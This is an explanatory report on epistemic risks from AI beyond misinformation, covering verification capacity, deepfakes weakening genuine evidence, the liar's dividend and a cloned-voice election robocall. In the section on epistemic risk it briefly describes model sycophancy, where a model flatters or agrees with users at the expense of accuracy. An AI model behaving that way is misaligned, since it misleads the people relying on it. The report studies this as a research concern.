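# Epistemic risks from rapid AI progress that misinformation frameworks do not capture

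## What misinformation frameworks cover and what they leave out

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic risks from artificial intelligence as threats to people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason soundly and keep their information environment healthy. This capacity depends on courts that weigh recordings, journals that review papers, voters who compare sources, and encyclopedias and forums where people share what they have learnt.

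Public debate about AI and knowledge has mostly concerned false content, such as fabricated videos, invented news stories and propaganda campaigns. Researchers and governments had frameworks for false content before today's chatbots existed. But AI may also damage a society's knowledge when nobody lies and nothing false appears. A court may give less weight to a genuine recording because convincing forgeries have become easy to make. A journal may receive more honest manuscripts than its reviewers can read. Programmers who get good answers from a chatbot may stop posting questions and solutions in public. Doctors at a hundred hospitals who consult the same model may all make the same mistake. Anyone assessing a warning about such harms first needs to know how much the older frameworks already cover, because their remedies may also work for the harms they cover.

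### How the frameworks sort false content

*Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, sorts harmful information by whether it is false and whether the person who spreads it means harm. Misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm, as when someone forwards a mistaken flood warning to family. Disinformation is false and shared to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm, such as private emails that a rival leaks to ruin a candidate. The executive summary, First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, gives two reasons for avoiding the phrase "fake news": it is too crude to describe the phenomenon, and politicians had begun to use it against news organisations whose coverage they disliked.

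Usage has since loosened. *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), uses "misinformation" for all inaccurate content that can mislead, whether or not the sender intends to deceive, and keeps "disinformation" for cases where that intent is apparent. The wider sense of "misinformation" suits AI better because the intent behind a language model's error is hard to establish or absent.

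*Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a 2019 paper by Camille François, proposes another scheme. An investigator can identify an online influence campaign by its actors (a state agency that poses as a group of local activists), by its behaviour (automated accounts that make a dozen people look like a crowd) or by its content (the harmful posts). A platform can then remove a network of fake accounts even if every post in it is true or a matter of opinion. So the complaint that misinformation researchers look only for false statements is out of date.

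### Four conditions

These schemes work best when there is a false or misleading item, a sender, a recipient who is misled, and someone who can check the item. Malinformation and François's behaviour category do not require the item to be false, but both still require a sender who means to harm or deceive.

The four conditions have made misinformation measurable. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that misinformation makes up roughly 1% to 10% of the civic and news content that people consume online, and 10% to 30% of content on contentious topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. Calculating such a share requires picking out individual items, checking them and labeling them. The usual remedies rely on the same conditions, since fact-checks and warning labels act on the item, while account removals and withholding advertising revenue act on the sender.

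The harms listed at the start each fail at least one condition. In the case of the genuine recording, the item is true and the person who submits it to the court is honest, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. It is already doubtful whether hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident, meet the condition of having a sender. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that hallucinations differ technically and conceptually from human misinformation, although the paper defines misinformation broadly enough to include unintentional errors. They are still false items, and a fact-checker can deal with them one at a time. The schemes are poorly suited to cases where one model gives the same wrong answer to thousands of people in private conversations that no checker sees.

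Some cases also have no misled recipient. The programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot is better informed than before, and the people who lose out are those who later search a public forum and find no answer there. The overloaded journal lacks the fourth condition. Its manuscripts may all be sound, but nobody has had time to check, and a scheme that sorts items into true or false and harmful or harmless has no category for unchecked items.

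The researchers who developed the older frameworks anticipated many of these harms. The First Draft summary already lists "declining trust in evidence" as a matter for attention and mentions communities that fail to share a sense of reality. But these concerns are not part of the classification scheme, and the definitions, prevalence figures and remedies based on it do not cover them.

### How a current risk list divides the ground

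Lists of AI risks now cover much more than false content. The largest, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), sorts 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains, each with subdomains. Five of the subdomains concern knowledge. The two right-hand columns of the table show whether each of these, as Slattery and colleagues describe it, meets the conditions of a false item and a sender with intent.

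| Subdomain | What it covers | False or misleading item needed? | Intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread incorrect or deceptive information | Yes | No |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Highly personalised AI-generated misinformation that encloses people in "filter bubbles" | Yes | Not specified |
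| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Large campaigns, surveillance, automated censorship and propaganda | Not always | Yes |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Trust in, or dependence on, AI systems that leads to harm | No | No |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing key decisions to AI, with the possibility that people become "cognitively enfeebled" | No | No |

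The separation is useful because the two kinds of risk call for different remedies. Accepting a false answer from a chatbot falls under 3.1. If someone accepts only correct answers but slowly loses the ability to judge them, that falls under 5.1 or 5.2, in a different domain.

The title of subdomain 3.2 is broad enough for almost everything in the opening examples, but its description covers only personalised misinformation and the bubbles that result from it. A flood of accurate but unchecked papers would pollute an information ecosystem in the ordinary sense, yet it would not fit the description. Slattery and colleagues themselves warn that researchers use the same term for different risks and different terms for the same risk. None of the five descriptions clearly covers genuine evidence that becomes less convincing, reviewers who fall behind, or people who stop adding to public knowledge.

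The repository also classifies the cause of each risk as a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interaction between the two and cases where the source framework left the cause unclear. About 21% of the coded risks landed in "other", and Slattery and colleagues note that existing frameworks rarely spelled out such interactions. Many of the harms discussed here belong in that category. For example, a reader may gradually stop checking what a chatbot tells her, though neither she nor the model has done anything that would appear in an incident report.

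### From false items to the system that produces knowledge

Other researchers start from the condition of the whole system, as Scharfbillig and colleagues do for social media in a JRC report. Platforms earn money from attention, and people are drawn to content that is negative or confirms what they already believe, so the feeds of different groups drift apart until the groups no longer argue from the same facts. Falsehoods are both a cause and a symptom of this process, which is why the report describes a policy that only fights misinformation as treating symptoms. It adds that people who manipulate information often aim to create general distrust more than belief in any particular claim.

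The report offers good support for looking beyond individual pieces of content, but weaker support for a claim about AI. It is a narrative review, in which experts select and interpret the literature. It adopts a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which governments begin to test remedies before research has firmly established the harm, which is a reasonable basis for choosing what to try. In the process it describes, recommendation algorithms play the main role, while generative AI amplifies the effects and can give people an "illusion of knowledge". The report finds only limited evidence so far that generative AI has transformed recent elections.

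The idea of epistemic security is older and more general. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. The threats it describes include technology that makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust, which can happen even when no source has lied. *Epistemic security*, a guidance page from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), distinguishes information integrity, which concerns the quality of content, from epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system through which a society knows what it knows.

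The evidence behind the concept comes largely from exercises. Seger and colleagues took workshop participants through invented but plausible crises. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, produced for the British think tank Demos, Seger (2026) used similar methods with a group of experts to identify seven areas for intervention. Such exercises can show where a society's response might break down, but not how often it does or how much of the trouble AI causes.

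In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising. Her argument does not depend on present conditions being dire or on threats getting much worse. If she is right, a survey showing that people are as well informed as they were ten years ago would not be enough to reassure us, because the decisions they face may have become harder. But unless someone measures the required level separately, no finding about the information environment could count against the worry.

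### Epistemic risk and its three mechanisms

The phrase "epistemic risk" was in use for AI before 2026. Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, interviewed John Wihbey of Northeastern University, who had published a paper on epistemic risk for democracy that May. Wihbey imagined an automated newspaper in a town that has lost its reporters. The system gathers public records and writes stories about the school board. Residents read them and come to the next meeting pleased or angry, and the system then reports on that meeting. Even if every story were accurate, a feedback loop between the software and its readers would now determine what the town argues about.

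Yang and colleagues, a group of thirty that includes several established misinformation researchers, give the fullest current account of the term. They name three main mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which covers deliberate misuse, for instance in politics, and unintended harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand a mental task to a tool. The third is feedback loops, among AI systems or between them and people, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues hold that these loops already make ideas more uniform and may in time lead to fragmentation.

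Only the first of these overlaps much with the older frameworks, and even there a persuasive argument need not contain a false statement. For the second, Yang and colleagues claim that AI enables offloading in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. That claim needs its own tests, since people said similar things about calculators and search engines.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, a person who has stopped working through arguments for herself may be easier to persuade, and what she then writes online may become training material for the next model. This chain is plausible but has not been measured. Separate studies that find persuasion and offloading do not establish compounding. Researchers would have to show that people who offload more are also persuaded more, and that the combined harm exceeds the sum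 of the two separate harms. Yang and colleagues call the amplification "likely", and that qualifier should stay. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason and learn, but not by default.

### Verification capacity

The three mechanisms do not cover the overloaded journal. The useful measure for that case is verification capacity, which is the number and difficulty of claims that a society or institution can reliably check in a given time. Singh uses the term when discussing this problem in the conceptual paper *Epistemic Destabilization*, and calls an oversupply of claims relative to the capacity to check them "epistemic inflation". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the same pressure on individuals, whose ability to verify may fall behind the volume, speed and complexity of what AI agents generate.

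A hypothetical journal illustrates the definition. It has 100 reviewers who each write five reports a year, and every manuscript needs two reports, so the journal can review 250 manuscripts a year. If submissions rise from 200 to 500, half of them get no review, even if every author is honest. If each manuscript also takes twice as much work to check, capacity drops to 125. The editor can restore capacity by asking for one report per manuscript instead of two, or for quicker reports, but then more errors get through, which is why the definition includes the word "reliably".

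AI can produce more claims to check, but it can also help check them, for example by verifying citations or rerunning an analysis. The net effect depends on whether checking capacity grows as fast as the number of claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that if people lose trust in the institutions that check claims, verification becomes both more necessary and less effective.

### The likelihood ratio

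Capacity concerns how much a society can check. The likelihood ratio concerns how much a single piece of evidence is worth. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence carries no information, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim. One updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio.

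Suppose a woman sees a wet street in the morning and wonders whether it rained in the night. In her town it rains on one night in five, so the odds before she looks are 1 to 4. The street is wet 95% of the time after rain, but only 5% of the time after a dry night, because of a burst pipe or a neighbour with a hose. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so the odds become 19 to 4, and she can be about 83% sure that it rained.

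Now suppose the town starts washing its streets on half of all nights, chosen at random. The street is then wet after about 50% of dry nights, so the ratio falls to 95 ÷ 50 = 1.9, and a wet street should make her only about 32% sure that it rained. Nobody has deceived her, but a wet street is now much weaker evidence of rain. If she doesn't know about the washing, she will still be 83% sure and will often be wrong.

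Easy forgery can weaken recordings as evidence, because it raises the probability that a convincing recording exists of something that never happened. A court can still check a recording by consulting a forensic examiner or a record of where the file came from, but every such check uses up some verification capacity.

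## How to tell a new threat from an amplified one

A harm can fall outside the misinformation frameworks without being new. Journals had backlogs of honest manuscripts before chatbots, and people have always kept some useful knowledge to themselves. The five questions below help an assessor decide whether those frameworks fit a harm and whether AI has changed it in a way that matters. The questions are a working method devised for this report, not an established test, and only the last has a published source.

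1. Would the harm remain if every statement were true?
2. Would it remain if nobody meant to deceive?
3. Do fact-checking, removal, labelling and media literacy still help?
4. Does a lower cost merely add more of the harm, or does it push an institution past a limit?
5. How much does AI add to what people could already do without it?

Truth and intent need separate questions because a true statement can be made in order to confuse people. In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) describes a tactic of Vladislav Surkov, once Vladimir Putin's media strategist. Surkov announced that he was secretly funding some of the groups that opposed Putin, but did not say which. The announcement could be entirely true and still make every opposition group suspect, though the confusion depended on someone intending to cause it.

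Some familiar remedies for misinformation may still work on AI-written text while others fail, so each has to be tested separately. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. A misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning regardless of whether they believed a human or a machine had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. Correcting the article's content afterwards did weaken its influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it entirely.

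The hypothetical journal described earlier can handle 250 manuscripts a year, so it could absorb a doubling of submissions from 100 to 200 but not a second doubling to 400. Anyone who claims that AI has pushed an institution past a limit should therefore say what the limit is and how close the institution was to it before AI.

An institution can also fail when it has plenty of staff. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes a hypothetical government agency that invites public comments and checks every sender's identity. Its officials treat a fluent, well-organised letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the issue. Once most people draft their letters with a chatbot, fluency stops being a sign of either, and the officials misread the public even though every comment is genuine. Suppose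 that half of the senders who cared strongly used to write polished letters, compared with 5% of those who hardly cared. The likelihood ratio of a polished letter, as evidence that its sender cared strongly, was then 10. If chatbots raise the two shares to 90% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5.

### The marginal-risk test

The question about what AI adds comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Open models are those whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download and run. Kapoor and colleagues asked how far such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They call this difference the marginal risk and assess it in six steps:

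1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. This does not make the six wrong, they point out, but none is enough by itself to show that open models have increased the risk. The study on disinformation, for example, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, such as keeping up fake accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is probably the larger expense. If writing takes up a tenth of a propagandist's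 budget, a model that writes for free lets him distribute only about 11% more propaganda for the same money.

The test can also find a large marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models make these much easier for non-experts to produce and plausible defences are hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too.

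Kapoor and colleagues' test covers only known risks of intentional misuse. Applying it to harms that nobody intends means replacing the attacker with an ordinary habit, and the defences with whatever used to keep that habit in check. Kapoor and colleagues do not extend the test this way, so a verdict that relies on the extension has less authority than one about misuse.

### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Answers that lead to it |
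|---|---|---|
| Amplified | An existing harm that AI makes cheaper, larger or faster, and that existing remedies still address | The mechanism has a precedent, and no institution or kind of evidence has passed a limit |
| Threshold | An existing harm that grows until an institution or a kind of evidence stops working, so that existing remedies fail | The mechanism has a precedent, but the assessor can name a limit and show that AI has pushed the harm past it |
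| New | A harm whose mechanism had no working equivalent before current AI systems | Nothing earlier worked in the same way, even on a small scale |

The table omits the answers about truth and intent because they show whether the misinformation toolkit applies, not whether the harm is new. "Existing remedies" means the remedies for the harm in question. For a backlog of manuscripts, an assessor should ask whether extra reviewers and stricter screening by editors still work. Fact-checking never cleared such backlogs, so its failure to do so now is no evidence that AI has changed anything.

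### A cloned voice before the New Hampshire primary

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an automated call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged voters to "save their vote" for November. The caller ID was a local political official's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an estimate of 25,000 voters reached, while Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* gives a figure of up to 20,000.

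The call was harmful only because it conveyed three falsehoods: that Biden was speaking, that the official had placed the call, and that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote in November. It also required someone who meant to deceive, since cloning Biden's voice and disguising the number were deliberate acts.

The familiar remedies suit it too. Election officials and reporters can announce that the call is fake, and phone companies can block the line it comes from. The correction has to reach the same voters before polling day, as it did with forged leaflets. Officials and reporters can correct one message sent in one batch of calls, but they might not keep up with a different call to every town on the eve of the vote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the cost of such deception is falling while the means of tracing and correcting it may not grow as fast.

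This threat is amplified rather than new, because automatic dialling and false caller IDs do not require AI, and a good impressionist could have recorded the message. Cloning the voice saved the cost of an impressionist and probably improved the likeness.

The call may have done a second kind of harm. A voter who has heard about it has less reason to believe a genuine recorded message from a president. This harm reduces trust in true messages, so the five questions need to be applied to it separately, and the verdict may be different.

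### A correct answer given in private

In the second case, a programmer gets a working fix from a chatbot, so she never posts her problem on a public forum, where others with the same error could have found the answer.

This harm remains even though every statement in the exchange is true and nobody meant to deceive. Misinformation remedies do not address it. A fact-checker would approve the answer, a moderator would have nothing to remove, and a label would be redundant because the programmer already knows that AI wrote it. Media literacy might make her better at using the chatbot. These remedies are meant to protect the person who receives the information, but this harm falls on other people.

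The public archive loses almost nothing when one question is missing. But a forum needs enough interesting questions to keep its experts coming back, and if they leave, the remaining questions go unanswered too. So there could be a limit to how many questions a forum can lose before its experts leave, although we would need to measure how close any forum is to it.

The marginal-risk test needs the extension described above to estimate what AI adds, because there is no attacker. Programmers could always get private help from colleagues, consultants and manuals. But colleagues are few and busy, and often they haven't seen the problem either, so many people had little choice but to ask in public. Chatbots largely remove this limit on private help, for everyone and at any hour.

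Private help therefore has a working precedent, so this harm is not new. It is amplified if credit, reputation points and appeals to contributors still bring in enough questions and answers, and it has crossed a threshold if they no longer do. It remains a possible threshold case until the figures on public contributions are clear enough to decide.

### Why more falsehoods need not mean more false belief

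*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known sceptical argument. It examines the fears that generative AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

More misinformation matters only if people read it. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand, not supply, limits how much people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. These users have no special access to false stories, but they go looking for them. They are often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. Since attention is finite, most of the extra supply will go unread.

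More realistic misinformation faces similar obstacles. Photoshop could already make false images look real, but many producers prefer cruder methods that work well enough for them. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help those outlets. Misleading content is so rare that its appeal would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content for AI to shift the overall balance towards misinformation.

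That multiplier depends on how rare misinformation is. If 1% of what people see is misleading, the ratio of reliable to misleading content is 99 to 1, and at 5% it is 19 to 1. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate 10% to 30% for contentious topics, which would make the ratio between 9 to 1 and about 2 to 1, so the argument is considerably weaker for those topics than for news in general.

On personalised misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that generative AI makes messages cheaper to write but not to deliver, and that political microtargeting has mostly had small effects. They also said that language models held no direct information about their users. This was no longer quite true two years later, when Simon and Altay (2025) acknowledged in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a longer paper on elections, that ChatGPT and Gemini had gained a memory of users' preferences and that models can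 infer personal traits from what people write. They still expect little effect, because experiments had found that tailored messages were hardly more persuasive than generic ones.

Simon and Altay make two other concessions in the 2025 paper. They now assume that cheap, high-quality production helps the makers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, which have a reputation to lose. They also accept that the quality of a fake matters a great deal in some settings, such as deciding guilt in a criminal case, so their argument leaves open how forgery affects courtroom evidence.

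They also argue that generative AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, since a blurred video from the BBC will convince more people than a sharp one from a stranger. The New Hampshire call counts against this claim, because the cloned voice and false caller ID gave it the credibility of people voters already knew.

These arguments justify scepticism about most warnings that AI will flood the public with lies, at least in the wealthy democracies from which Simon, Altay and Mercier take most of their evidence. They do not apply to institutions that cannot choose what to read, such as an agency that has to consider every comment and so cannot ignore a thousand letters the way a newspaper reader can ignore a thousand false stories. They also do not apply to the programmer, who wants an answer and gets a correct one. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the errors that chatbots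 make by accident. The 2025 paper compares such errors to the mistakes of friends and colleagues, which people handle every day. That comparison works for a single conversation, but unlike friends and colleagues, a chatbot can make the same mistake with a million people at once.

### Earlier panics over doctored pictures

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that fake video has precedents. William Mumler made "spirit photographs" by exposing a plate more than once, and in 1869, after his trial, the *New York World* asked who could now trust a photograph. In 1871 Eugène Appert produced pictures of atrocities by members of the Paris Commune. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately and replaced their heads with those of Commune members. A historian in the 1930s still took the results for genuine photographs of staged events. In the 1920s the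 *New York Evening Graphic* printed composite pictures of current scandals. In 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything" because of digital retouching.

Photography survived as evidence because, Habgood-Coote argues, trust in recordings rested on a practice with rules, not on recordings being hard to fake. As newspaper photographers built a profession, they made "faker" a term of abuse and came to treat doctoring a news picture as an offence against the trade. On this view, deepfakes break rules that people were already breaking, for instance with misleading edits and old footage passed off as new. They make recordings less reliable without changing the kind of knowledge that recordings provide.

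Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He cited the clumsy fake videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022 as a sign that convincing fakes were hard to make, but by January 2024, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, listeners could hardly tell the cloned Biden voice from the original. His argument about rules does not depend on fakes being clumsy, but it has a different weakness. A profession can punish a photographer who has a reputation and a job to lose, but not someone posting from an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote replies that online communities can police fakes too, and cites a 2014 campaign in which Black feminists exposed Twitter accounts posing as Black users.

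His history also shows that such repairs can take decades. Newspapers routinely retouched photographs in the 1880s, and manipulation became less common only after the 1930s. If fakes improve within months, a remedy that slow may come too late to prevent much of the harm. The precedents are a strong reason not to call faked recordings new, but they leave open whether faking could cross a threshold this time.

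### Weak institutions as the underlying cause

Doctorow agrees that AI is an epistemic disaster but disputes that it is the root cause. Nobody can personally check food hygiene, building codes and the software in car brakes, so people rely on public agencies that hear evidence and make rules in the open. In his account, large companies captured many of these agencies years ago, and AI is an "opportunistic infection" in a system that was already weakened. For example, he says fraudulent calls from "your bank" succeed partly because real banks ring their customers and demand personal details before explaining why they called.

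This essay relies on examples and offers no way to divide the blame between captured agencies and AI. It does suggest that similar AI tools should do less damage in countries whose regulators have kept the public's trust, a prediction researchers could check.

Even if Doctorow is right about the cause, AI can make matters worse. When an agency has lost staff and credibility, a smaller rise in submissions or fakes is enough to push it past its limit. His argument therefore makes "threshold" a more likely verdict for weak institutions. It also widens the choice of remedies, since rebuilding an agency may do more good than restricting a model. The argument barely applies to the programmer, who would stop posting even if every regulator were honest.

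### Where the procedure goes wrong

An assessor may call a threat new because its scale is new. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a "structural shift" from disinformation as a craft to disinformation as an industry, as the cost of each additional fake falls towards zero. A fall in cost is consistent with both "amplified" and "threshold". To decide between them, the assessor would have to establish whether some institution has stopped coping.

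Loth and colleagues' main evidence is a survey of 21 experts, recruited by invitation and referral in the second half of 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts rated the threat from deepfake video at 6.4 and from AI-generated text at 6.1 on average. The bottom of the scale is worded in terms of risk beyond what existed before generative AI, but the top is worded only in terms of how severe the risk is. An expert who considers fake video a grave but old problem could therefore reasonably answer 7. The ratings measure the experts' overall concern without separating out how much AI has added to the threat.

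Assessors also miss precedents because they search under the new name. Habgood-Coote calls this the "neosemantic fallacy", the assumption that a new word must refer to a new kind of thing. A search for the history of deepfakes goes back only to about 2017, so it misses earlier times, going back to 1869, when people could no longer tell whether a picture was genuine. Describing the harm without mentioning AI, and then looking for earlier cases that fit, can help assessors find these precedents.

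The easiest mistake is probably to count content instead of harm, because content is easier to count. We could know whether the New Hampshire call reached 20,000 or 25,000 voters without knowing how many stayed home because of it. If it reached 25,000, the loss would be 250 votes if one listener in a hundred stayed home because of the call, but only two or three if one in ten thousand did.

The same mistake can distort the programmer's case. A forum might receive 1,000 questions a week, 900 of which its archive already answers. If chatbots take over all 900, traffic falls by 90% and the archive loses nothing of value. If they take over only the 100 original questions, traffic falls by just 10%, but the archive stops growing.

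## Testing whether recordings and online identities still count as evidence

The reason recordings counted as evidence determines how much an episode like the New Hampshire call should make people doubt genuine ones. A video of a mayor taking a bribe used to be convincing because hardly anyone could have made it unless the mayor had taken the bribe.

### How forgeries weaken a genuine video

Suppose a voter hears a rumour about such a bribe and thinks it has a 1% chance of being true. If the mayor did take the money, there is a 50% chance a video of it will appear. If he did not, there is still a 0.05% chance a convincing video will appear, because faking one takes actors, make-up and skill. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000. A video therefore moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99, and the voter can be about 91% sure.

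Then cheap software raises the second figure from 0.05% to 5%. The ratio falls to 10 and the odds reach only 10 to 99, so she should be about 9% sure after seeing the same video, even if it is genuine.

The philosopher Don Fallis gives the general version of this argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). In his account, a video carries more information the higher its likelihood ratio. Deepfakes, realistic recordings made with machine learning, add false positives and so reduce the information carried by all videos, including genuine ones.

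Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that false positives may well increase but the threat remains negligible, so the disagreement is about the size of the increase. If forgeries raised the second figure only from 0.05% to 0.06%, the voter could still be 89% sure. The true figure probably varies greatly with the subject, since far more people would want to fake a video of a candidate in the last week of a campaign than one of a stranger parking a car.

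### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings also make testimony more reliable, partly by correcting false statements after the event. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, and soon had to resign.

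The other way is less visible, and Rini thinks it matters more. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it honestly and carefully. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, people have less reason to be honest and careful, and less reason to believe strangers about public events.

One objection is that people still mostly believe one another despite the long history of doctored photographs. Rini answers that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that a forger with the right software can respond when challenged. A sceptic used to be able to ask for a second recording from another angle. Two independent videos with a ratio of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 100 and make the voter about 50% sure of the bribe, but the second adds almost nothing if one forger can produce both. Rini also told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*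 (2019) that people could fall back on video and audio when photographs became easy to alter, but that there may be nothing left after those.

In 2020 she predicted that strangers' testimony might lose much of its credibility "within a few years". To test this, researchers would have to find out whether people lie more about public events when they believe recordings can no longer settle what happened.

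### What courts can do with evidence that anyone can fake

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) imagine a worst case in which fakes cost nothing to make and no expert or program can distinguish them from genuine recordings. They place these fakes in a courtroom, where both sides have strong motives to cheat. Two videos might then contradict each other about the same event, with no clue in either as to which is false. They conclude that it would be rational under those conditions to distrust almost any recording taken by itself.

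Diamantis and colleagues still expect courts to cope, because courts have dealt with lying witnesses for centuries. Medieval courts left some of these disputes to God's judgment by having the accused carry a hot iron for nine paces, then inspecting the burns for infection three days later. After the Church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, people had to decide who was lying. Lawyers now question witnesses and compare their stories with other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues would have them treat a recording in much the same way, by asking who made it and what else supports it.

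This history is good evidence that courts can function without trustworthy recordings, but not that their verdicts would be as accurate. Diamantis and colleagues themselves describe people's record at detecting lies as dismal. Close questioning about every video also takes time, which a court with a backlog may not have.

Outside court, viewers can use a simpler rule, which Diamantis and colleagues take from the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris: rely on footage from sources they already trust. This works for someone watching the evening news, but it doesn't help the newsroom decide whether to broadcast a stranger's clip. A forger can also put the newsroom's logo on a fake.

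### The liar's dividend

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the phrase "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a 2019 law review article. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily escape blame by calling genuine evidence fake.

The liar benefits when people think fakes are common, even if they are rare. If the true chance of a forged bribe video is still 0.05% but the voter has read enough about deepfakes to assume 5%, she will be 9% sure when she should be 91% sure. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can therefore do some of the damage.

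Politicians already use the tactic. Diamantis and colleagues note that in August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. People can also sincerely doubt genuine footage. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents believed he was dead and the army had faked the video. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

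The best measurements of the dividend come from five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians. In the main experiments, some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. A comparison group saw no reply.

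Both replies to written stories raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of the comparison group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who had read a reply. When the story was on video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain. The exception was in November 2022, when the reply that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same reply had produced no significant gain in February 2021.

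Participants may have trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake. But differences in the politicians' replies could also explain part of the gap. A politician answering a written story only had to deny it, while one answering a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake. The experiments also predate today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection than it did in 2022.

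AI does not account for all of the liar's dividend, because politicians have always been able to deny a story, though calling it misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial. False claims of misinformation generally did not reduce trust in the media, and in a further experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

### How well people and software spot fakes

The ratio would recover if viewers could recognise fakes. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites an experiment in which participants did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones, and overestimated their own ability. Loth and colleagues cite other research in which suspicion did not make people more accurate. Suspicious viewers reject more genuine videos as well as more fakes.

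Software does better, though its performance depends heavily on which fakes it is tested on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 paper by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Those fakes are now two years old, and a detector trained on them may fail on the output of newer generators.

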